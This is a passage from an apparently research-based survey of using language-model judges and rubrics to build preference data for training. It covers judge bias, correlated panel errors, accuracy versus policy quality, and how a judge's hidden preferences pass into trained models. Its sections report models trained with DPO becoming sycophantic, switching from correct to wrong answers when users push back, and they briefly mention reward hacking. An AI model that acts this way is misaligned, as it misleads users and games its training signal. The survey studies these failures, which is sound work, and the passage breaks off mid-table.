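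Lin's judges also showed no family preference. Luna's configurations gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet's configurations gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. The six judges were also similarly lenient, all within 0.012 of the panel's average. The official answers probably explain much of this agreement. On 12 of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answers made no measurable difference to reliability. When Lin removed the official answers too, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks and reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Most requests in preference data have no official answer, so Lin's judges worked in easier conditions than RLCF's.

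Without that anchor, judges err in both directions. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one decision model and three language models gave lower average scores than human raters on six of seven graded datasets. On learners' essays, people placed 36% of scores in the top two of five levels, while none of these judges placed more than about 4% there. Even uniform strictness matters for preference pairs, because a judge that rarely uses the top levels can't separate a good essay from an excellent one.

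In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, four of five judges were more lenient than human experts. The study's rubric mostly lists faults, so a lenient judge misses the errors the rubric is meant to find. A judge with little average bias can still be unreliable. Grok 4.3 scored some answers far too high and others far too low, and the errors almost cancelled out.

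### Negative criteria

A criterion can be negative because it deducts points for a fault or because its wording contains a "not". Both kinds can lead a judge to give the wrong verdict. For example, if an email invents an excuse, the correct verdict on the earlier criterion that penalises this is "true", but a judge that associates "false" with bad answers may reverse it. An otherwise perfect email with an invented excuse would then score 1.00 instead of 0.80, an honest one would score 0.80 instead of 1.00, and the dishonest email would become the chosen answer.

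In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how often wording alone changes a verdict. They used 12 criteria for emotional support conversations, each in a positive and a negated form with the same meaning. Six inexpensive judges gave the two forms different verdicts in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. When the verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, so these errors can be detected without human labels. The rate varied widely between judges. On short constructed Korean dialogues with Korean criteria, it was 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude had written the criteria, which may have helped the Claude judges.

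In one case, a counsellor ended a conversation with a summary. The criterion, translated from Korean, was "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the counsellor had summarized, but then wrongly marked the criterion as violated. A developer who read only the explanations would miss the error.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria, which should have reversed the judge's verdicts. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict only 16.8% of the time on one model's answers and 32.2% on another's. They also tested the judge on pairs of answers to the same criterion, one written to meet it and the other to violate it. The verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7% of pairs.

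These numbers are alarming, but they come from one small judge, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the answers. Some reversals may not have been exact opposites. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "recommends against the drug". Stronger judges do much better on ordinary criteria. In Peng and colleagues' test on research reports, where guessing would score 50, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7.

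Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criteria alone. This doesn't prove bias by itself, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier can learn which ones.

Negative criteria also made judges more likely to overrate their own answers in Pombal and colleagues' tests on HealthBench, as did criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

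The remedies take little effort. Han and Kim recommend positive wording where possible. For criteria that must describe a fault, *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal work, includes a note in the judge's prompt that "true" means the fault is present and the answer should lose points. Developers can also write a criterion in two equivalent forms and check whether the verdicts match, which doubles the judge calls for that criterion.

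### Can a panel of judges correct these errors?

The argument for using a panel of judges is that their errors will cancel out. If three judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But the majority is right only 80% of the time if they always err on the same pairs, and the panel still costs three times as much as one judge.

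Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether different judges' errors are independent. They took the 84 wrong verdicts on graded criteria in which the decision model Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets, and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same criteria. Of the language models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. With more expensive language models, 94.8% matched. For a second decision model's confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts matched, compared with an expected 47.9%.

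Some of these shared errors are debatable. Where several people had rated the answers, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The judges may have shared a defensible view that the rounded average of the human scores didn't reflect. Even in these cases, asking another model adds little independent evidence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel is really worth. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

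$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. However many judges a developer adds, the formula never exceeds $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Its best member scored 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. These tasks don't use rubrics, but Kohli found the same two effective votes when the judges chose between pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, though that panel did beat each of its members. Its judges' errors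 had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

Panels of judges are better at correcting biases that differ between members than errors that all members share. A vote can reduce self-preference because most members didn't write the answer. It can also reduce order effects if some judges lean towards the first score level and others towards the last. But it won't help if every member is too strict about essays or misses the same factual mistake. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

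A panel of $k$ judges needs $k$ times as many calls as a single judge, but most of the benefit may come from the second judge. Among Lin's judges, average reliability was 0.923 with two and 0.922 with six. A larger panel mainly protected against an unlucky choice of members. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest saving money by consulting extra judges only when the first is unsure. That could help with uncertain verdicts, but it would miss confident errors, which are the ones other judges are most likely to repeat. A checking program or a human rater is more likely to catch them, because neither depends on what the models have in common.

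## Does a more accurate judge give better training data?

A more accurate judge does not reliably give better training data. Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy as the share of answer pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. That share can rise even as the rubric becomes less faithful to the instruction, and it often poorly predicts the quality of a policy trained on the judge's labels.

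### Why did a less accurate judge train a better policy?

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues compared their checklist scores with two reward models on RewardBench, a test of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Scores from | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
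| Skywork | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklists | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

ArmoRM also scored higher than the checklists on ordinary chat, 96.9 to 90.0. But the model trained on RLCF's pairs followed detailed instructions better than models trained on either reward model's pairs.

This is partly because the researchers wrote the RewardBench checklists without looking at any sampled answers, so they did not test quite the same kind of checklist that they used in training. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench also don't measure safety or reasoning, as RewardBench does. On AlpacaEval, which covers general requests, the more accurate judge, Skywork, did train the better policy.

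A judge's accuracy may better predict how well the trained policy does when the accuracy test resembles the policy's task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 copies of an 8-billion-parameter policy, each trained with a different reward model. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the policies did. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

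Other studies found weaker or less consistent links. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. The paper links this to a form of Goodhart's law. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high because of the reward model's errors. Average accuracy doesn't measure how large the errors are among the top scores.

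Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that their test predicts well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy could do much worse if the reward model came from a different line of models, so developers can't choose a reward model by its score alone.

### What does accuracy leave out?

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the distance between scores matters as well in online reinforcement learning. They measure it with the reward variance,

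$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives to instruction $x$. The time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

Suppose a judge gives gibberish 0 and every readable email between 0.90 and 0.92, always in the right order. A policy that often writes gibberish would learn well from this perfectly accurate judge, but one that always writes readable emails would learn very slowly. A less accurate judge that spread the readable emails between 0.3 and 0.9 could help the second policy improve faster, so the best judge for one policy may not be the best for another.

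The proof doesn't cover DPO, but narrow gaps also make it harder to build reliable preference pairs.

A judge can also make the right choice for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The same reasoning could easily produce the wrong label when the clinical answer has the bullets.

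Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 points on three tests. They used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They then used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the judges' reasons with reference reasons. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the test, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

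Across all the judges used for training, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average scores. A stricter measure, which counts a choice as correct only if its reasons are also sound, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B, though. Among the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons, so a "sound" reason means one that agrees with Gemini's. The evidence that reasons matter is decent, but the evidence that plain accuracy is nearly useless depends heavily on RRM-32B, which is a bad judge.

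*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that the model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

### How can better accuracy come from a worse rubric?

Liu and Wang tested this by retraining ReVeR's rubric writer with GRPO on 7,118 preference pairs, without changing its judge. The reward was 1 if the judge, using the writer's rubric, scored the preferred answer higher, and 0 otherwise.

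The rubrics were compared with the experts' criteria in RubricBench to measure how well they matched the task. Precision is the share of generated criteria that mean the same as an expert's criterion, and recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated list covers. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Measure (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, average over eleven tests | 68.1 | 69.1 |
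| F1 against expert criteria, instruction-following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| F1 against expert criteria, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Share of hard rules, instruction-following | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Pairs with tied scores, instruction-following | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The reward explains the change, because a tie gets 0. Suppose the user wants an answer in Spanish, and both answers in the pair are in Spanish. The hard rule "written entirely in Spanish" gives both the same score, so it adds nothing to the rubric's reward. A graded quality, such as the accuracy of the explanation, gets a score from 0 to 100 and will almost always separate them. Even if the judge's scores on that quality are no better than chance, the rubric's average reward is 0.5.

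The rubrics stayed at about five criteria, so the new qualities tended to replace requirements. The retrained writer no longer covered some of the expert criteria, including "Is the response written entirely in Spanish?" and one that required six asterisks before the final summary. In the chat rubrics, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%, while the share containing "each" fell from 7.1% to 4.3%.

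After the retraining, the judge was right on 77.1% of the instruction-following pairs decided by hard rules, but on only 46.5% of those decided by graded qualities, which are vaguer. The second figure is slightly worse than chance, though it still scores higher than a tie would.

In a preference dataset, a reversed pair does more harm than a tie. The reversed pair trains the policy in the wrong direction, while a developer can drop the tie and lose only the work of judging it. With ties excluded, accuracy with the retrained writer fell from 63.6% to 63.0% on the instruction-following pairs and from 54.6% to 52.8% on the chat pairs. Its apparent gain on instruction-following, from 61.0% to 62.1%, therefore came entirely from having fewer ties. The retrained writer's pairs also didn't train a better policy with DPO.

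The fall in F1 may overstate how much worse the rubrics became, because the matching was strict. For the question "how to drink water", the experts' rubric required a clear step-by-step structure. The retrained rubric writer's criterion, that the answer be "sufficiently clear and organized to be followed", did not count as a match. But matching the experts does seem to matter when the instruction has firm requirements. On the instruction-following pairs, the retrained system picked the preferred answer 37.0% of the time when its rubric covered none of the experts' criteria and 72.0% when it covered three. The chat pairs showed no such pattern.

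Lai and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they trained a judge instead of a rubric writer. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for choosing the right answer raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices that were based on unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

### Can the same scores produce different training data?

With the same accuracy on every criterion, a judge's scores can produce good or bad pairs depending on how a developer combines them. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model designed engine bodies. A successful design had to be feasible, which includes being printable, and close to a mass budget. One score predicted feasibility and another measured how close the predicted mass was to the budget.

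The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements. Cieślak and Łubiński ranked them, paired the top four with the bottom four, and trained on the resulting 4,000 pairs with DPO. Only the ranking rule changed between runs. Most of the rules were weighted sums of the form

$$r = w\,s_F + s_M,$$

where $s_F$ is the feasibility score and $s_M$ the mass score. The exception was a hard gate, which put every design with a predicted chance of feasibility below one half at the bottom and ranked the rest by mass.

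In the table, the feasibility gap is the difference between the shares of chosen and rejected designs that were actually feasible. The mass gap is how much larger the typical mass error was among the rejected designs than among the chosen ones, on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows the trained policy's successes per design, averaged over three runs.

| Ranking rule | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Success rate |
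|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $w = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 |
| Sum, $w = 0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 |
| Sum, $w = 0.005$ | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 |
| Mass score only | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.190 |

With equal weights, the feasibility score dominated the ranking because it varied about ten times as much as the mass score. The chosen designs were feasible much more often than the rejected ones, but their masses were hardly better, so the policy learned little about mass from these pairs. In the gate's pairs, the chosen and rejected designs differed clearly on both criteria, and the policy trained on them succeeded more than twice as often as the one trained on the equal-weight pairs. Only 9.9% of the pairs were the same under the two rules.

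A sum can work as well as a gate if the weights are right. With $w = 0.1$, the sum's pairs differed on both criteria by nearly as much as the gate's pairs, and a policy trained on them did equally well, although the two sets shared only 15% of their pairs.

The weight that trained the best policy was not the best at choosing a design. On a separate set of requirements, $w = 0.005$ was the best of 13 weights at picking a successful design out of 16, but its preference pairs trained a worse policy than pairs from $w = 0.1$. Choosing a design depends only on which one ranks first, while a preference pair also needs a useful rejected design.

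These results don't provide a method that works for every task. On mathematics problems with a required answer format, the sum and the gate produced nearly identical policies, with success rates of 0.647 and 0.642. In a preregistered test on a different engineering task, a rule for choosing a balanced weight did not match the gate in any of three model families.

Still, the imbalance could easily arise in a checklist. If a program scores each email either 0 or 100 on the word limit, while the judge scores nearly every email between 80 and 95 on politeness, the word limit will affect the ranking far more than its weight suggests. A developer can check for this before training by comparing the average scores of the chosen and rejected answers on each criterion.

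### Why can a good judge look worse as the policy improves?

Developers may also retest a judge during training, on the policy's latest answers. If they have labels only for overall success, they might check whether a judge that scores one criterion gives successful answers higher scores than failed ones. Cieślak and Łubiński show that this check can fail because the policy has learned the criterion.

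This case uses two requirements from the email example, keeping to 80 words and naming another day. An email succeeds only if it meets both. The judge under audit checks only the word limit, and always checks it correctly.

The audit measures the AUC, which is the probability that a random successful email gets a higher score than a random failed one, with ties counting as half. There are two kinds of failure. Some emails are too long, and others keep to the limit but name no day. If $q$ is the share of failures that keep to the limit, then a random failure is too long with probability $1-q$ and within the limit with probability $q$. Averaging over the two cases gives

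$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$, the figure the developer wants, is the AUC against emails that are too long. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUC against emails that fail only because they name no day. A perfect judge of length always scores successful emails above overlong ones, so $A_{\text{own}} = 1$. It can't tell a successful email from a short one that names no day, so those comparisons are all ties and $A_{\text{cross}} = 1/2$. Its overall score is therefore $1 - q/2$.

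| Out of 100 emails | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 20 | 60 |
| Too long | 60 | 2 |
| Within the limit, but no day | 20 | 38 |
| $q$ | 20/80 = 0.25 | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| **AUC of the perfect length judge** | **0.875** | **0.525** |

The policy now succeeds three times as often, and although the judge hasn't changed, its audit score has fallen to 0.525, almost chance. The developer also can't tell from this score how good the judge is, because a judge that got every overlong email the wrong way round ($A_{\text{own}} = 0$) would score the same if it slightly favoured emails that name a day ($A_{\text{cross}} \approx 0.553$).

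The audit can even rank a worse judge higher. Imagine a second judge of length that is partly swayed by whether the email names a day, with $A_{\text{own}} = 0.8$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.7$. Before training it scores 0.775 and loses to the perfect judge's 0.875. After training it scores 0.705 and wins against 0.525. The order changes once $q$ passes

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}} + \Delta_{\text{cross}}} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.2} = 0.5,$$

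where each $\Delta$ is the size of the gap between the two judges on that kind of failure.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed the same fall in real training runs. As the share of feasible designs from the engine policy rose from 26% to 87%, the feasibility judge's AUC for predicting overall success fell from 0.80 to 0.51, while its AUC for detecting infeasible designs stayed above 0.9. On the mathematics problems, the answer-format judge's AUC for predicting overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still identified wrongly formatted answers almost perfectly.

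They also found a case, in Reddit comments labelled for emotion, where the worse judge got the higher audit score. Adding a gratitude score to an annoyance detector lowered its AUC for detecting annoyance from 0.679 to 0.570 but raised its audit score from 0.442 to 0.681. They picked this combination after looking at the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

A developer who trusts the low audit score might retrain a judge that was working. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with small classifiers that check whether signal-processing programs for heart recordings fit a device's limits. The original classifiers were perfect or nearly perfect. Retraining them on the improved policy's outputs, with overall success as the label, lowered their AUC on the original models' outputs to between 0.52 and 0.91. Using the correct labels for the device limits prevented most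 of this drop, but in one of four settings the AUC still fell to 0.765 because the new data contained too few programs that broke the limits. Mixing in older outputs, including programs that broke the limits, kept the AUC at 1.000 in all four settings.

Nobody has yet shown this damage with a large language model as the rubric judge. The formula applies to any judge, but only when developers audit a single criterion against overall success. They can avoid the problem by labelling the criterion directly.

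### What should an audit hold fixed?

An audit should first define what it measures. To test a judge that checks whether responses stay within a word limit, the audit needs labels for whether they do, not labels for overall preference. Developers should also report ties separately from reversals, because they affect preference data very differently.

The mix of answers should stay fixed too, and it should include enough failures of each criterion. Collecting these failures from the current policy gets harder as the policy improves. In the email example, finding 50 overlong emails would mean checking about 67 failed emails before training and about 1,000 after. It is easier to store failures from earlier versions of the policy and rescore them whenever the judge changes.

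If labels for each failure are too expensive, developers can run two audits with known and different mixes. As Cieślak and Łubiński show, the two scores are enough to recover the missing number. The audit score changes in a straight line as $q$ rises, so extending that line back to $q = 0$ gives

$$A_{\text{own}} = A_1 + q_1\,\frac{A_1 - A_2}{q_2 - q_1} = 0.875 + 0.25 \times \frac{0.875 - 0.525}{0.95 - 0.25} = 1.$$

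This works only if each kind of failure is as hard to judge in one audit as in the other. Emails from before and after training may not meet this condition, because a policy that used to write 200 words may now write 83, which is much harder to judge by reading alone. Developers should therefore build both mixes from the same stored answers.

A stored set can show that the judge hasn't deteriorated, but it goes out of date as the policy changes, so it can't show whether the judge can separate the policy's current answers. Razin and colleagues found that this ability is essential for fast learning. Testing it requires a fresh sample of the policy's answers, with a label for every criterion.

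Even a good audit of a judge doesn't measure how useful its preference pairs are for training. To compare two judges on that, developers have to train a copy of the same policy on each judge's pairs, keeping the instructions, sampled answers and selection rule the same. In RLCF, scoring took far longer than training, so an extra training run would add little to the total time.

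## Do a judge's leanings pass into the trained model?

They can. In controlled experiments, a judge's unrelated preferences have reached the policy through the judge's labels alone. Models trained with DPO also pick up preferences and habits that barely appear in their training pairs. In ordinary training, it is harder to show that the judge is responsible, because the models that write the answers and the filters that select the pairs can have the same effect.

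### How a small tilt adds up

Suppose half of all sampled emails end with an offer of further help. No criterion mentions such offers, but when only one email in a pair includes an offer, the judge picks that email 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 pairs, we would expect roughly the following.

| Who offers further help? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both emails | 2,500 |
| Neither email | 2,500 |
| Only the chosen email | 3,000 |
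| Only the rejected email | 2,000 |

The offer of help appears in 55% of the chosen emails and 45% of the rejected ones. Someone who read 100 pairs would probably miss this, because on average the offer would appear in only 10 more chosen emails than rejected ones, and chance typically shifts that difference by about 7. Over 10,000 pairs, the expected difference is 1,000, and chance typically shifts it by only about 70. DPO adds up the updates from all the pairs. Updates from features that are equally common in chosen and rejected emails mostly cancel out, but the extra 1,000 updates towards offering help do not.

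The effect on the policy can be much larger than the tilt in the labels. If nothing else separates the emails, the DPO loss is smallest when the policy's implied preference matches the judge's 60%:

$$\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_{\text{with}} - \beta \log \rho_{\text{without}}\big) = 0.6, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{\rho_{\text{with}}}{\rho_{\text{without}}} = \Big(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

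With $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that used to offer further help in half its emails would end up doing so in 98%. Real training usually stops long before this limit, and other differences between the answers compete with the offer.

The judge is not the only possible source of a tilt. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* considers pairs in which one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one. If a trait appears in a share $p_c$ of the first model's answers and $p_r$ of the second's, the trait alone predicts the label with accuracy

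$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

For shares of 55% and 45%, that is 55%, and collecting more pairs doesn't bring it closer to chance. An average can also hide a tilt. If bullet points are more common in the chosen answers to maths questions but less common in those to casual questions, the overall difference may be zero, but the policy can still learn both habits. Using many models weakens such tilts, because the model with the habit writes some of both the chosen and the rejected answers.

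RLCF takes both answers in a pair from the policy, so neither side starts out with more offers of help. If the chosen and rejected answers differ in how often they offer help, the difference has to come from the scoring, the filter or a real link between offering help and answer quality. The rubric can also contribute, because wording that passes validation can still shift labels on other data, and later the policy trained on those labels.

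*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's labels alone can pass on its preference. A neutral model wrote all the answers, which were lists of numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal chose between them. After DPO on these choices, the neutral model's stated preference moved towards the judge's favourite for two of the three animals tested. In that test, the researchers read the judge's choices from its internal probabilities. When the judge instead compared two answers and wrote down its choice, as judges normally do, the effect was weak and sometimes went in the opposite direction. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found small shifts in 17 of 48 settings when a model trained directly on a judge's scores.

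### Brands that the pairs hardly mention

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for unstated preferences in models that people use. He asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and then pick one. In 26 categories, the brand models picked most often differed from the one they named most often. For running shoes they named Nike but picked Brooks, and for browsers they named Chrome but picked Firefox.

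To find out when this taste develops, Parikh tested three open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. Parikh gave each version a list of three brands and asked, "Which one would you pick?" He measured how probable the usual pick was compared with the usual name, and averaged the result over two orders of the list. The table shows how much this relative probability changed during DPO.

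| Model | Change (percentage points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | +16 | 7 to 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +11 | 6 to 16 |

On this measure, supervised training before DPO and reinforcement learning after it made little difference. Yet in 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs, Parikh found only three chosen answers and one rejected answer that recommended the usual pick. His search covered requests that mentioned a category together with a word such as "best" or "recommend", so it could have missed less direct associations.

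The same thing happened with choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% before any post-training, 27% after supervised training and 67% after DPO. The probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

DPO probably strengthened associations that the models already had. Before any post-training, Tülu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference pairs could change the model's pick without mentioning browsers, perhaps just by favouring answers that sound like considered advice over obvious ones.

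Parikh suspects that this preference comes from the judges. The best evidence is from Tülu 3, because GPT-4o rated all its preference pairs. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favoured, DPO moved Tülu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

That result is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the judge's influence. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the version that rated the pairs. Models from every major lab also tend to pick the same brands, so a move towards GPT-4o's choice may equally reflect the preferences of the 22 models that wrote Tülu's answers. Olmo 3 has no single judge, and half its pairs had none. Parikh tested for a move towards the brands favoured by Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in that half. The two Olmo models moved by −4 and +3 points, and both intervals included zero.

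The largest shift in the table is the least certain to affect users. When Olmo 3 7B picked from lists it had written, the probability of the usual pick rose from 37% to 51% during DPO, but the model actually chose it only 36% of the time, up from 34%, and 42% after reinforcement learning. All three models come from one lab and share much of their training recipe. The study therefore gives good evidence that DPO changes preferences hardly mentioned in its data, but only weak evidence that the judge's own taste is the cause.

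### More agreement without a judge

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference pairs made without a judge passed on more of one habit, giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer, than pairs made with a judge. This suggests that judges are not the main source of unstated preferences, at least for this habit.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. After each answer, the user replied with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In the large-against-small pairs, Qwen3-32B generated every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one.

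| Model and training | Switched to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.5 |
| After DPO on the full dataset | 31.6 |
| After DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1 |
| After DPO on large-against-small pairs only | 38.1 |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 11.4 |
| After DPO on its own judged pairs | 7.0 |
| After DPO on large-against-small pairs for the same instructions | 27.0 |

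The Olmo 3 pairs that no judge had rated increased agreement about three times as much as the judged pairs did. In Tülu 3, where a judge rated every pair, agreement fell slightly. These results are strong evidence that the judge is not the only cause.

Differences between the models that wrote the answers explain the results better. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The researchers made 15 sets of answer pairs, varying the writers, and compared the models trained on them. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

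Size itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives in 46.4% of the time and the larger one 27.1%. The trained model gave in 17.9% of the time when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers, and 11.9% when the larger model did.

Hardly any of the pairs show this habit. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 data consists of conversations with several turns, and an automated search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. Another model rated 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the habit. But its rate rose with the number of random large-against-small pairs used in training, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. We would expect this if each pair contributes a little.

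The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers also seems to matter. Training Olmo 3 to imitate only the chosen answers raised the rate to just 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both raised it to between 32.4% and 44.5%.

Olmo 3 gave in more often after DPO only when the user's challenge was vaguer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, it already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and 96.7% afterwards. Reversing the labels is not a remedy. The model trained on reversed labels almost never gave in, but its accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%.

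Judges may still contribute. The judged Olmo 3 pairs raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. One explanation is that more capable models give in more often and also write more of the chosen answers. In that case, a judge could pass on the habit just by correctly preferring better answers. Comparing the two halves of the Olmo 3 data can't settle this, because they differ in both who wrote the answers and how they were labelled.

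### Length as a measured case

Length is easier to trace than taste or agreement because developers can measure it in the pairs before training. *Olmo 3* reports that, before filtering, the chosen answer in a fifth of the judged pairs was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one. For pairs that matched a large model's answer against a small model's, the figure was 564 tokens. Although the two gaps are similar in size, the paper attributes the first to judges' preference for longer answers and the second to larger models' longer outputs.

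With the 100-token limit on length differences in the conversational data, the trained model wrote much shorter answers. It scored lower on tests that reward long working, especially in mathematics, but people almost always preferred it in the developers' informal trials. After reinforcement learning, it also performed better than the version without this limit. The developers think this is because the 7-billion-parameter model could write at most 8,000 tokens per answer at that stage, and a more concise model could make better use of them.

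This shows that a filter can change an inherited habit, but not where the habit came from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* comes closer to isolating the judge's effect. It labelled the same answers in two ways, once by the size of the model that wrote them and once with a GPT-4o judge. The model trained on the judge's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the other model's. Only the labels differed, so they must account for the extra length, although some of the longer answers may have been better.

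Correcting a length bias can leave other biases in place. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the chosen answer was longer in 81% of pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in a judged dataset with many writers. Chosen answers did not skew longer when both models were from the OLMo 2 family. But for one of these model pairs, a simple classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, distinguished chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems with an AUC of 0.83.

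### Separating the judge, the answers and the filter

To separate the three causes, developers could train one model for each combination of the options below, keeping the starting policy, instructions and number of pairs the same.

| Possible cause | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | a judge from one model family | a judge from another family, with the same rubric |
| Source of the answers | the policy writes both | two models from a varied pool |
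| Filter | limit the difference in length | drop the same number of pairs at random |

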